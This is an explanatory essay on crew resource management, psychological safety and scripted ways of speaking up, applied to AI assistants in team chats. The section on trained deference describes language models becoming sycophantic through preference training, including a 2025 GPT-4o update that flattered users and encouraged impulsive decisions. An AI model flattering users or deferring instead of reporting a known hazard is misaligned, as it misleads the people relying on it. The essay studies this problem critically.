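# Speaking up in teams: crew resource management and psychological safety as models for AI teammates

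## Speaking up in human teams, and what an AI teammate is

Speaking up in a team means telling a more senior colleague about an error or hazard without waiting to be asked. Airlines train first officers to do this and hospitals train nurses to do it, and both treat silence about a known hazard as a failure of duty. Software companies have begun to place AI systems in group conversations, where the AI may have information that the people lack. Whether an AI teammate should have the same duty as a junior pilot or nurse depends on what the duty consists of, so it is best to start with the accidents that led airlines to teach it.

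### Tenerife and Portland

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a runway at Tenerife, in the Canary Islands. The captain of a KLM aircraft had begun take-off in fog while a Pan American aircraft was still taxiing on the same runway. On the cockpit recording, the KLM flight engineer asks whether the other aircraft is clear, and the captain says it is and continues the take-off. More than 580 people died, according to a history of crew training by the firm Agility Visual.

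The second accident killed far fewer people but had more influence on training. As the crew of United Airlines Flight 173 lowered the landing gear on the approach to Portland, Oregon, on 28 December 1978, they heard a thump, felt the aircraft swing to the right and got a green light for the nose wheel only. The captain decided to circle at 5,000 feet while the crew checked the gear and the flight attendants prepared 181 passengers for a rough landing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) calculated in its *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979) that the aircraft had about 13,300 pounds of fuel when the circling began and burned about 220 pounds a minute, which gave it about an hour.

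The cockpit recorder picked up every remark about fuel, and AVweb's *Close-Up*, a reprint of the report, gives the times. At 17:48 the first officer asked the captain what the gauge showed. "Five," the captain said, meaning 5,000 pounds, and a moment later he said the feed pump lights were starting to blink, as they do at about that level. Five thousand pounds was enough for about 23 minutes of flight. At 17:50 the captain asked for landing figures that assumed another fifteen minutes in the air and three or four thousand pounds of fuel left at the end. The flight engineer objected that fifteen minutes would "really run us low on fuel here". At the rate they were burning fuel, fifteen more minutes would have left well under 2,000 pounds.

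At 18:02, with the airport about five nautical miles away, the flight engineer reported about three thousand pounds of fuel, "and that's it". The captain replied with an instruction about the boost pumps in case the gear folded on touchdown, and the aircraft kept flying south, away from the runway. Four minutes later the first officer told him they were about to lose an engine. The captain asked why twice before the first officer said "Fuel." The aircraft crashed in a suburb at about 18:15, and ten people died.

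The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's failure to monitor the fuel and to respond properly to what his crew told him about it. It listed as a contributing factor the failure of the first officer and the flight engineer "either to fully comprehend the criticality of the fuel state" or to get their concern across. The investigators could not tell whether the two men had grasped the danger and understated it, or had never worked out how little flying time the remaining fuel allowed. They found that the first officer had made "several subtle comments" but had not said outright that the aircraft should be on the ground until an engine had stopped. They also thought that a captain's stature and management style could push a crew to conform to his way of thinking.

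A paragraph in United's operations manual, dated six months before the crash, required crew members who noticed a departure from safe practice to advise the captain immediately. The crew still ran out of fuel on a clear night, despite an accurate gauge and a blinking light. The Board recommended that airlines teach captains the merits of participative management and teach everyone else in the cockpit to be assertive.

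### From personality seminars to trained behaviour

The Portland crash was part of a pattern. In *Dyads and Triads at 35,000 Feet* (1984), the NASA psychologist H. Clayton Foushee cited a review of jet accidents worldwide between 1968 and 1976 that found more than 60 in which a breakdown in crew coordination played a significant part. In some, captains ignored warnings, and in others a crew member did not pass on necessary information.

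A 1979 NASA workshop for the industry on such accidents produced the label Cockpit Resource Management, later Crew Resource Management (CRM), which trains flight crews to use all available information, equipment and people, including challenges from juniors. *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) reports that United started the first comprehensive American programme in 1981, with help from consultants who had written courses for corporate managers. Pilots sat in an intensive seminar and diagnosed their own managerial style. In "Lost on the Moon", a popular exercise in courses of that time, they ranked the supplies they would need to survive there. Most pilots accepted the training overall, but some denounced it as "charm school" or as an attempt to manipulate their personalities.

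The party games were not the only problem. Shively, Lachter and colleagues point out in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)* (2018) that a personality assessment may predict how well someone will perform without showing them what to do differently. Over about two decades, airlines shifted to behaviours that an instructor can observe and grade, such as holding a briefing, stating an intended action aloud so that a colleague can check it, and offering information without being asked. Crews now practise these in full-length simulated flights alongside engine failures and approaches. The training also expanded to include flight attendants, dispatchers and mechanics.

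The current form of the training is called threat and error management. It is based on the premise that every crew will make mistakes, and it presents CRM as a set of defences against them. Helmreich and colleagues give the example of a wrong waypoint in the flight computer, which can end with an aircraft flying into a hillside. A careful briefing may prevent the error, a cross-check before anyone executes the entry may catch it, and a crew that keeps monitoring its position may still notice in time. On this view, a junior's challenge is one more cross-check, so a captain has less reason to hear it as an insult. The approach also calls for airlines not to punish honest errors. American Airlines set up a confidential scheme on those terms and received nearly six thousand reports from its pilots in two years.

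Helmreich and colleagues did not expect anyone ever to draw strong conclusions about crew resource management training from the accident rate, because accidents are so rare and courses vary so much. Observers on ordinary flights did find that crews behaved differently after training, provided it included simulator sessions and refresher courses. But in surveys a few years later, pilots' acceptance of the basic ideas had slipped. Every airline also had a small group who rejected the training, and remedial courses did little to change their minds. American courses worked poorly in countries where questioning a superior is considered disrespectful.

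Medicine borrowed the model. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes TeamSTEPPS, a team training programme for hospitals. One page, *Tool: Advocacy and Assertion*, tells staff to speak for the patient even when that means questioning authority. It describes health care, the military and commercial aviation as steep hierarchies that have had tragic failures because subordinates kept quiet or leaders would not listen. Much of the programme consists of set ways to phrase a concern. In one of its practice cases, a physician decides that a patient can go home after a heart attack, and the nurse then finds on a last check that the patient's blood pressure and heart rate are substantially raised. The physician's decision was correct given what he knew, but the nurse has a duty to speak up because the readings are newer.

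### Voice, authority gradient and psychological safety

Organisational researchers use the word voice for informal, discretionary communication of concerns, ideas or problems to someone who may be able to act on them. Discretion distinguishes voice from following a procedure, such as reading out a checklist item. A pilot who remarks that the fuel looks low is using voice, because the pilot could have said nothing.

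The choice is harder across an authority gradient, the difference in status and experience between team members that can make a junior reluctant to object. Foushee describes a 1971 experiment in which captains at a large airline pretended, in a simulator, to become subtly incapacitated during a final approach in bad weather. About a quarter of the flights hit the ground because the first officer did not take over. Some captains of the period gave their crews reason to fear them, but a copilot may also hesitate with an approachable captain. Foushee quotes a confidential report from a copilot who watched his captain climb through an assigned altitude and mentioned it too quietly to be heard. The copilot wrote that the captain was approachable and that he himself had "no real reason to hold back". He blamed a habit, common among copilots, of double-checking everything before they say anything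 to the captain.

Psychological safety describes a whole team, not the gap between two of its members. The usual definition comes from Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard. Her *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) defines it as a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error or objecting, without being punished. This is different from getting along. Foushee notes the psychologist Irving Janis's work on "groupthink", in which close-knit groups share less of the information that unsettles them, even when it is forced on their attention.

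CRM teaches crew members what to say and sets the expectation that they will say it, and psychological safety is the condition under which they do. United's manual shows that a rule does little without practice or a receptive captain. A warm team can also lack the skill if its members have never learned to interrupt. Aviation's threat and error management doctrine assumes that pilots always speak up, admit mistakes and ask for help. *Psychological Safety on the Flight Deck*, a Flight Safety Foundation article, reports research in which that assumption did not always hold, and concludes that without it the safety model is "little more than hopeful rhetoric".

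### What an AI teammate is

An AI teammate is an AI system that takes part in a group's work and can address the group, whereas a tool serves one person at a time. The boundary is less firm than this definition suggests. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, start from a recent review's definition, which requires people and AI to work interdependently towards a common goal, with shifting roles and mutual sharing of intents. They ask how a researcher could use it to tell a teammate from a tool, or what it means to share a goal with an AI, and find no clear answer in the literature. By contrast, anyone can check whether a system can address a group.

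Little of the research on "human-AI teams" concerns groups. Hughes and Habli analysed 53 papers with experiments on such teams, and in 34 of them the team was one person and one AI, often playing a game or sorting images. The AI gave advice in 32 studies and managed others in two. In the scheme they use, advising means offering expert help without authority over the person who receives it, which is roughly a first officer's position when he comments on the fuel. In most of these experiments, though, only one person hears the advice and no other teammate could have given it.

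In November 2025, OpenAI began offering group chats in ChatGPT, in which several people share one conversation with the model. The company said it had taught the model to follow the conversation and decide when to respond and when to stay quiet. Making that decision separates such a system from the two kinds of machine that people already know.

One is the cockpit alarm, which gives a preset signal whenever a condition its designers chose in advance holds. The feed pump lights on Flight 173 worked as designed, and the captain found their blinking "about right" because it agreed with the gauge. But the lights could not compare 5,000 pounds of fuel with his plan to stay up for another fifteen minutes, because that required following the crew's conversation.

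The other is the one-to-one chatbot, which does follow a conversation but speaks only when its user types. It has a single listener, who came to it with a question. An AI in a shared chat or a meeting can make an interjection, a contribution that nobody asked for at that moment. Like a junior colleague, it has to judge whether the point is worth interrupting for, whom to address, and how hearing it in front of others will affect a senior person. NASA researchers, including Shively and colleagues, have proposed extending CRM to machines of this sort.

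### A migration and a failed backup

In a hypothetical case, a small engineering team shares a chat with an AI assistant that can read the team's messages and server logs. One afternoon, the team's lead writes that she will run the database migration tonight. A migration changes how a database stores its records or moves them to a new system, and if one goes wrong, teams usually restore the data from the latest backup. The assistant can see in the logs that last night's backup failed, but nobody in the chat has mentioned the failure or asked the assistant anything.

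If the migration goes badly, the team will have to fall back on an older copy and will lose whatever customers have entered since. An automatic alarm may well have already gone out at three in the morning, in a channel that people skim, but the alarm isn't connected to the lead's plans. A one-to-one chatbot would tell her about the backup if she thought to ask. The assistant has both the plan and the log, just as the crew over Portland had both the fuel reading and the captain's fifteen minutes.

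Like the physician in the AHRQ's example, the lead has made no mistake given the information she has. The sentence in United's 1978 manual would require a crew member in the assistant's position to tell her at once. That rule is harder to apply to the assistant, because the case leaves out facts that a human colleague would weigh almost without noticing. The lead may know about the backup and have taken another copy by hand. Two other engineers may have read the same log and be about to tell her. The case also doesn't specify whether she could reverse the migration in a minute or not at all.

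## Why people stay silent and why AI systems do

If the assistant in the migration case says nothing, the lead goes ahead without knowing that her latest backup is missing, just as she would if an engineer had read the same log and kept quiet. But the two silences have different causes, so a remedy for one may not work for the other.

### What a warning costs the person who gives it

Before speaking up about a hazard, a person has to recognise that something is wrong and be sure enough to risk being mistaken in front of others. She then weighs the chance that speaking will help against the possible harm to herself. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) explains that someone who admits an error or asks for help may look incompetent to people who may have a say in promotions, raises and project assignments. The speaker bears this risk immediately and alone,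 while the benefit is uncertain and goes to the whole team.

Roughly, a crew member speaks up if p × B is greater than C, where p is her estimate of the chance that speaking will prevent harm, B is how much preventing it matters to her, and C is what she expects to lose by speaking. Crew members don't calculate this, but the formula helps sort the reasons people give for keeping quiet.

For *Silence That May Kill*, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) collected such reasons from 1,751 airline crew members, who said they had stayed silent in half of the episodes in which they could have spoken up. First officers and pursers (chief flight attendants) were silent most often and captains least. A blog post, *Speaking Up?* (2017), reproduces the detailed tables, which cover one European airline. The first row below gives each group's average on a scale from 0 (never speaks up) to 100 (always speaks up).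 The other rows give the percentage of each group that named each reason for staying silent in a situation they remembered. Most people named more than one reason.

| | Captains | First officers | Pursers | Flight attendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking up, 0–100 | 87 | 31 | 28 | 58 |
| Fear of damaging relationships | 53% | 43% | 15% | 42% |
| Fear of punishment | 0% | 23% | 67% | 81% |
| Feeling that it would be futile | 0% | 33% | 23% | 51% |
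| Safety seemed to conflict with efficiency | 21% | 14% | 70% | 29% |
| Time pressure | 20% | 11% | 41% | 13% |
| Fear of a negative label | 3% | 29% | 21% | 6% |

Futility lowers p, and most of the other reasons raise C. The reasons that raise C vary with the job. Four in five flight attendants feared punishment, but first officers, who sit beside the same captain for hours, worried more about that relationship. Silence did not simply increase down the ranks. Flight attendants, the most junior group, scored about twice as high as the pursers who supervise them. The captains' figure is hard to compare with the others because captains have no superior on the aircraft, but about half of them had still kept quiet to protect a relationship.

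Pilots still hesitate to speak up after decades of crew resource management training. Perkins and colleagues (2022) surveyed 822 airline pilots for *The Persistence of Safety Silence*, and two-thirds said that as first officers they hesitated to raise a safety concern between one and ten times a year. Some described captains who micromanaged them or made demeaning remarks. Pilots who hesitated may have spoken up anyway, but even one withheld concern can lead to an accident.

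Surveys like these can count only the hazards that people noticed and remember. Accident investigators can see that nobody corrected an error, but they don't always know why. The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covered 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990, including the one at Portland, and identified 302 errors by the crews. Seventy of these were failures to monitor or challenge someone else's error. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, and first officers made 54 of them. In 53 cases, the Board had named the unchallenged error as a cause of the accident.

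The Board could not determine whether the silent crew member had missed the error or had seen it and kept quiet. The sample also leaves out every flight on which a challenge worked, since those flights landed safely. A "failure to challenge" could be a challenge that came too late, as at Portland. Cockpit recordings from other accidents show that crews usually did say something.

In the study, 40 per cent of the unchallenged errors were tactical decisions by the captain, although such decisions made up only 22 per cent of the errors that a colleague could have caught. Most of these unchallenged decisions were omissions, such as failing to abandon an unstable approach and try again. If a first officer points out that the captain has not switched on the transponder, nobody will argue, but telling the captain to abandon a landing questions his judgement. An omission also provides no clear moment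 to speak, so a first officer may wait in the hope that the captain is about to correct it himself.

The migration has some of the same features. The lead has left out a check rather than entering a wrong command that a colleague could point to. She still has until tonight to remember it.

### Teams that report more errors

If fear of the consequences keeps people quiet, teams with less fear should report more problems. Edmondson found evidence of this in the early 1990s, when she joined a Harvard study of medication errors in hospitals. She expected units with better leaders and teamwork to make fewer errors, but her *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) reports that, across eight units, the rate of detected errors was higher where staff gave better ratings to their nurse manager and their unit.

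She concluded that a detected error rate reflects both the errors people make and their willingness to report them. Differences between the units fit her interpretation. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, and one nurse there said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad". In the open units, managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. Still, eight units is a small sample, and the correlation alone cannot rule out that the well-liked managers ran units that made more errors.

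In her 1999 study, Edmondson tested the idea on a larger scale at an office-furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. She surveyed 53 teams, from factory crews to product developers, and received answers from 427 people in 51 of them. To measure psychological safety, she asked, for example, whether the team tended to hold a mistake against the person who made it. She also measured what she called learning behaviour, which included asking for help, seeking feedback and discussing errors. Managers outside each team who received its work rated the team separately.

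Across teams, psychological safety and learning behaviour had a correlation of 0.80 (1 would be a perfect match). Both scores came from the same people in the same survey, which tends to inflate the correlation. Outside managers' ratings of learning behaviour are a better check, and their correlation with psychological safety was still 0.60. The correlation between psychological safety and the managers' ratings of team performance was 0.47. Teams also felt safer when their leader coached them and the company gave them enough resources and information. Teams confident in their own abilities did more learning too, but that link disappeared once Edmondson took psychological safety into account. These findings are all correlations from one company, and discussing errors within a team is easier than telling a superior to stop.

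Nembhard and Edmondson (2006), in *Making It Safe*, surveyed staff of 23 neonatal intensive care units and found that people of higher professional status felt safer speaking up. The gap was smaller where leaders invited contributions and showed that they valued them. *Speaking Up in Ad Hoc Multiteam Systems* found a similar pattern among 1,490 crew members of a European airline. Crew members with higher status or more inclusive leaders tended to feel safer, and those who felt safer tended to speak up more. However, the effect of a leader's inclusiveness did not extend to communication between cabin and cockpit. Whether pursers spoke up to the pilots was linked instead to how safe they felt within their own cabin crew.

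### How training teaches a model to agree

An AI model has no career to protect and can go along with a bad plan without being intimidated. Trained deference is a model's tendency to agree with or defer to people because its training rewarded doing so. It can arise from the ordinary method of making models helpful.

That method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts with a model that already writes fluent text. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and people choose the one they prefer. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r, so that the scores predict these choices. The usual formula puts the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so equal scores mean an even split. Finally, the developer adjusts the first model towards answers that score higher, with a penalty for moving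 too far from where it started.

Suppose two answers are equally good, but one agrees with the user, and raters pick that one 55 times in 100. The formula scores the agreeing answer about 0.2 higher. If the last stage works perfectly, it multiplies the odds of that answer by e^(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the odds rise about sevenfold, so a model that agreed half the time before training agrees about 88 per cent of the time afterwards. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is standard, and a slight preference among raters becomes a strong one in the model.

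Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that in the kind of comparisons developers use for training, people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that eleven models endorsed what users had done about 50 per cent more often than people did, and that participants rated the sycophantic answers as better.

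On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published that May, the company explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

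OpenAI's standard tests before the release had looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the model, but some expert testers had reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy, and it went ahead on the basis of the test and trial results. The testers' comments were about as specific as the Portland first officer's remarks before the engines began to fail.

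*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would keep their answers to mathematical and medical questions when challenged. The models gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in about 15 per cent of cases. In about 44 per cent they moved from a wrong answer to the right one, so yielding is not always a fault. The developers have since replaced those models, and these percentages may not hold for the systems on sale in late 2026.

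Agreement within a group can also sway a model. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, gave models reasoning problems along with the answers of several simulated participants. The models made more mistakes when the others agreed on a wrong answer, and the size of the majority and the length of their earlier interaction both affected the result. If two engineers have already replied "sounds good" to the lead's plan, an assistant with the same tendency is more likely to agree too. But the simulated participants had no rank, so the experiment did not test whether models give extra weight to a boss.

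All of these tests begin with a question to the model. In the migration case, nobody has asked the assistant about the hazard, and a model that defends its answers well when challenged might never raise a problem unprompted.

### Silence without deference

A model may also say nothing for reasons unrelated to agreement. For example, unlike a first officer who hears the captain and keeps quiet, it may not have run. A language model computes only in response to a request, and the software around it determines when to send one. Many workplace assistants respond only when someone types their name. In a chat set up that way, if the lead posts a message about tonight's migration without naming the assistant, the model doesn't process it.

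Companies have reasons to build quiet assistants. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and surveyed 1,534. The employees disagreed over whether AI should take initiative at all. The researchers also cite earlier work in which people could see the same monitoring by an AI as either help or supervision. A vendor that wants few complaints will therefore find it safer to ship an assistant that stays quiet.

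Ordinary preference training gives a model a lot of practice in how to reply but almost none in deciding whether to. Raters compare two answers to a message sent to the model, and silence is seldom one of the options. When OpenAI introduced group chats, it had to teach its model separately when to stay quiet.

A model can also stay silent because it lacks context. Even with permission to read the server logs, it won't see last night's entries unless the software includes them in its input or the model searches for them, and a cheerful message about a migration gives it little reason to search. As with the NTSB's problem, a failure to notice looks the same from outside as a failure to speak.

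Finally, an assistant may be silent because it was told to be, much like a junior crew member whose captain has asked for no talking below 10,000 feet. The company that sets it up can write standing instructions, and one such as "reply only to direct questions" would stop it from mentioning the failed backup in the chat.

An engineering team can find out why its assistant didn't report a failed backup by changing one thing at a time in a copy of the chat. If the assistant reports the failure as soon as someone mentions it by name, it had the information and its settings kept it from speaking. If it still praises the plan, the team can ask directly whether last night's backup succeeded. A correct answer points to deference, and a wrong or empty one suggests that the backup log never reached the model.

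### What helps a person and what helps a model

For people, most remedies reduce C, the downside of speaking up, or raise the hope that it will help. In the survey by Perkins and colleagues, captains fostered more psychological safety when they asked for feedback and admitted that they could be wrong. This works over time because colleagues remember it. A first officer who sees a captain thank someone for a correction will expect the same treatment next week.

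A lead could write the same words to an AI assistant, and they might help, but for a different reason. "Tell me if I've missed anything" is an instruction to the model, and it lasts as long as it stays in the text the model receives. The lead's record of never punishing anyone has no effect on a model that has no access to it. Reassurance without a request to speak up gives the model very little to act on.

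Punishment does have a counterpart in training. If users give unwelcome interruptions a thumbs-down and the developer trains on those ratings, later versions of the model will interrupt less. The lead's irritation could therefore make assistants at other companies slightly less likely to speak up. One person's rating may also conflict with the interests of the rest of the group. If a warning embarrasses the lead but saves two engineers a night's work, she could give it a thumbs-down while the engineers don't rate it at all.

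Changing the model therefore means changing what its developer rewards, what instructions it receives and what tests it must pass. OpenAI took steps of this kind after the GPT-4o episode, though only to address sycophancy. It first changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, then restored an earlier version of the model. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks and to let behaviour problems block a release.

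Aviation's experience carries over most directly to testing. The NTSB was concerned that a first officer might complete simulator training without ever having to challenge anyone, because the captain might fly perfectly, so it suggested having the flying pilot make a deliberate error. A software team can similarly plant a failed backup in an invented chat and count how often the assistant mentions it. The team can then run the chat a hundred times with a junior engineer announcing the plan instead of the lead, or with three colleagues approving it first. Unlike a first officer repeating a flight, the assistant wouldn't remember the earlier runs.

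### Deference without fear

People also keep quiet when they are not afraid, so the contrast between a frightened person and a trained model is too simple. The copilot Foushee described spoke too softly to be heard even though he found his captain approachable. In interviews with 19 first officers in Türkiye, fear of damaging relationships came up, but so did gaps in their knowledge of the rules and reliance on the captain's experience.

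Rank can shape what a junior believes about a colleague's ability before either speaks. In *Status and Cockpit Dynamics*, Milanovich, Driskell and colleagues (1998) gave student aviators identical biographies of two colleagues, one labelled pilot and the other copilot. The students rated the pilot higher on everything, including teaching ability, which is unrelated to rank. They judged people only on paper, so the experiment doesn't measure how strong the effect is in flight. But psychological safety does not directly correct this belief, so a first officer who thinks the captain is better at everything will doubt his own reading of the fuel gauge, however friendly the captain is.

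Confidence in one's own judgement may matter at least as much as the expected reaction. Toy, Daly Guris and colleagues (2019), in *Development of a scale to measure intrapersonal factors influencing speaking up*, studied 81 anaesthetists at one American hospital, 62 of whom also rated how likely they would be to speak up in imagined cases. Those more confident that they could recognise and communicate a problem were much more likely to say they would speak up, whether or not they were sure that harm would follow. Those who disagreed that it was better to defer to senior staff were also much more likely to say so. Expecting to gain respect by speaking up had no significant effect. However, the researchers did not ask about punishment, and people who say they would interrupt a surgeon may not do it.

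This kind of deference is closer to a model's. In both cases, the person or model has learned from past experience to give weight to who is speaking, and reassurance does little to change that. Companies also reward people for agreeing, through the promotions and project assignments that Edmondson describes, so changing what a firm rewards can help its human staff too.

Giving weight to who is speaking is often reasonable. Captains usually know more than first officers, and the lead probably knows more about migrations than anyone else in the chat. Her experience is a good reason to trust her plan for moving the data, but it doesn't show whether last night's backup finished, which the assistant can check in the log.

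## How to word a challenge: graded assertiveness

A crew member who notices a hazard and decides to mention it can still fail to get it across. On 13 January 1982, an Air Florida Boeing 737 took off from Washington with snow and ice on it and crashed into the Potomac River. Ground staff had de-iced the aircraft, but it then waited another 45 minutes for clearance to take off. During the wait, the first officer pointed out the ice on the back of another aircraft, called de-icing "a losing battle" and suggested another look at the tops of the wings. The captain said he thought they would be going in a minute. During the take-off run, a frozen indicator gave the crew a false reading of engine power. The first officer said the reading didn't seem right, and the captain told him it was. The first officer disagreed again, paused for seven seconds and said, "Ah, maybe it is."

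Ute Fischer, in *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, uses this exchange to explain why hints fail. Unlike a direct request, a hint has at least two meanings, the literal and the intended, and a listener may respond only to the literal one. For example, a remark about icicles can sound like conversation about the weather. A listener may also mistake politeness for indecision and discount the concern. Fischer cites an earlier analysis of cockpit conversations in which captains were less likely to act on a first officer's suggestion when it was indirect.

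### From hint to command

Fischer, a communication researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and Judith Orasanu of NASA surveyed 157 male pilots from three large American airlines to find out how pilots word a correction (*Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, 1999). Each pilot read eight short accounts of a colleague making a mistake at the controls and wrote down exactly what he would say. In one, the radar shows heavy rain 25 miles ahead and the colleague keeps flying towards it. The 69 captains corrected a first officer and the 88 first officers corrected a captain, but the incidents were otherwise identical.

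About four in five answers were requests for the other pilot to do something. The researchers sorted these into six classes, according to how plainly the speaker said what should happen and how hard he pressed for it. The table gives their examples for the radar incident, from most to least direct. The last column adds invented equivalents for the database migration.

| Class | In the cockpit | In the team chat |
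|---|---|---|
| Command | "Turn 30° right." | "Postpone the migration." |
| Crew obligation statement | "I think we need to deviate right about now." | "We need a working backup before we migrate." |
| Crew suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." | "Let's run a new backup first." |
| Query | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" | "When would you like to rerun the backup?" |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." | "I think it would be wise to wait." |
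| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." | "The backup log looks bad." |

Captains used commands three times as often as first officers, who used hints three times as often as captains. Both became more direct as the danger grew. Commands rose from 47 to 63 per cent of captains' requests. The three most direct classes rose from 24 to 47 per cent of first officers' requests, largely because crew obligation statements rose from 4 to 16 per cent. But hints were still the first officers' most common choice when the risk was high.

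Embarrassment also affected the wording. In dangerous situations, first officers hinted more when the captain had made a humiliating mistake, such as flying through an assigned altitude, than when the mistake was a small oversight.

Some first officers were less reluctant to use commands. Fischer and Orasanu gave the same incidents to 376 pilots in three European countries, where the gap between captains and first officers was smaller. In one of the countries, first officers switched mainly to commands when the risk was high. The employer may also matter. In an earlier report, *Cultural Variability in Crew Communication*, Fischer found that commands made up 4.5 per cent of first officers' requests at one American airline and 13 to 15 per cent at the other two. When the researchers surveyed a small group of women pilots, rank again predicted how direct they were, but gender did not.

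All of these answers came from pilots working through a booklet, with time to choose their words. The answers also cover only the first attempt, so they don't show what a first officer would say after the captain dismissed it.

### What listeners prefer

Fischer and Orasanu then asked 63 pilots to imagine that they had made the mistakes themselves. The pilots rated, on a scale from 1 to 9, how well each wording would get them to do what the speaker wanted. Both captains and first officers rated crew obligation statements above commands, even when the risk was high. Captains also gave low ratings when first officers asked permission to act, as in "You want me to ask for clearance to deviate around this weather?"

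Half of the pilots saw each request with a reason attached, such as the storm cells on the radar. They rated the requests as more effective and no less direct than the other half did. Giving a reason therefore does not weaken a request, and it lets the listener check whether the speaker has understood the problem.

Captains also rated hints highly, which is hard to reconcile with the Air Florida crash. The method partly explains this. The researchers defined the best wording as one that suited the problem "while maintaining a positive crew climate", which favored politeness. The raters had just read a description of their own mistake, so they were unlikely to miss a hint. Many of the first officers' hints were also specific. A captain who has climbed too high and hears "Clearance was to 9000!" knows to descend, whereas a comment about icicles could be a suggestion to go back for de-icing,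 check the wings or just be careful.

### The scripts

Airlines and hospitals teach staff set ways to voice a concern instead of hinting at it. Most use graded assertiveness, which means raising the concern in steps, from a question to a demand to stop.

PACE stands for probe, alert, challenge and emergency action. Robert Besco, a psychologist and retired airline captain, developed it for copilots in the 1990s. *Speaking Up?* gives a version for hospitals. The speaker first probes with a question ("Do you know that...?"), then gives an alert about the likely result ("I think that will cause..."). At the challenge step, the speaker says outright that the plan will do harm. At the emergency step, the speaker tells the other person to stop. The early steps let the senior person correct a mistake without losing face, and they spare the junior a confrontation that may be unnecessary. In an emergency,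 the speaker can skip them.

CUS is shorter and uses three fixed phrases: "I am concerned", "I am uncomfortable" and "this is a safety issue". It came into medicine from United Airlines, and the hospital programme TeamSTEPPS now teaches it. A variant, CUSS, replaces "uncomfortable" with "unsure" and adds "stop". Colleagues with the same training will recognise the phrases as a warning even if the speaker sounds calm. But the phrases express only how worried the speaker is, so she also has to state the facts.

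The assertive statement that AHRQ teaches has five steps: open the discussion, state the concern, state the problem, offer a solution and obtain an agreement. The nurse whose heart patient has worse readings than the physician saw could use one sentence for each step: "Could I talk to you about the discharge? I'm concerned about sending him home. His blood pressure and heart rate have gone up a lot since you saw him. I'd like to keep him here until you've examined him again. Is that all right?" The nurse ends with a question so that the physician has to accept or refuse the solution, not just acknowledge it.

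In advocacy with inquiry, the speaker states what they see and think and asks about the other person's reasoning. Rudolph (2007) took the method from writing on reflective practice, or how professionals examine their own assumptions, and used it to train instructors who debrief simulation participants. Most medical educators could do it reliably after about two days of lectures and practice, though expertise took much longer.

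The same pairing works during a procedure. In an example from *Speaking Up?*, a colleague plans to give a spinal anaesthetic to a patient with a platelet count of 80,000 (platelets help blood to clot). The speaker mentions the plan and the count, says she learned not to give one below 100,000, and asks the colleague to clarify. She asks sincerely, since the colleague may have a good reason for the plan. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (APSF, 2013) advises speakers to be curious for the same reason. It also quotes a slogan from an American Airlines course about attending to what is right and not who is right.

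Under the two-challenge rule, a person whose concern gets no adequate response must raise it again. AHRQ traces the rule to human factors experts who wanted to protect airline captains from momentary lapses of judgement. The second attempt should be firmer than the first. In the platelet example, the speaker's second challenge is to say that the spinal is unsafe, propose a general anaesthetic and ask what the colleague thinks. If that fails too, she must take stronger action, such as going to a supervisor.

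AHRQ recommends using the rule only when someone may be at high risk of harm. APSF adds that an organisation needs to adopt it as policy. A junior who repeats herself is then following a procedure her superior has agreed to, so he has less reason to treat her as insubordinate.

The person being challenged has duties too. Under the two-challenge rule, he must acknowledge the concern. If a colleague "stops the line" over a serious breach of safety, work must stop until the team resolves the problem. In advocacy with inquiry, he must also explain his reasoning. If only junior staff have learned a script, a senior colleague may take "I am uncomfortable" as a remark about the speaker's feelings.

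### Whether training works

Courses in these scripts can change how people feel about speaking up, what they do and what happens to patients or passengers, but most of the evidence is about feelings. In *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen (2014) reviewed studies of training and found three in which more people felt able to speak up afterwards. Only two showed a change in behaviour.

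Confidence in speaking up is a poor predictor of whether people do it. In *U Can't Touch This* (Schmutz, Grande and Sax, 2022), two-person teams anaesthetised a manikin twice while a doctor working with the researchers deliberately broke minor hygiene rules. Participants initially rated their confidence in speaking up at 5.5 out of 7, yet none of them said anything in the first round. Between rounds, twelve teams received information on hygiene. Eight others received the same information, but also thought about what held them back and learned a simple way to raise a concern. In the second round, the teams with the extra training spoke up 13 per cent more than the others, although their confidence hadn't changed. The paper reports no significance test, and with only twenty teams the difference could be due to chance.

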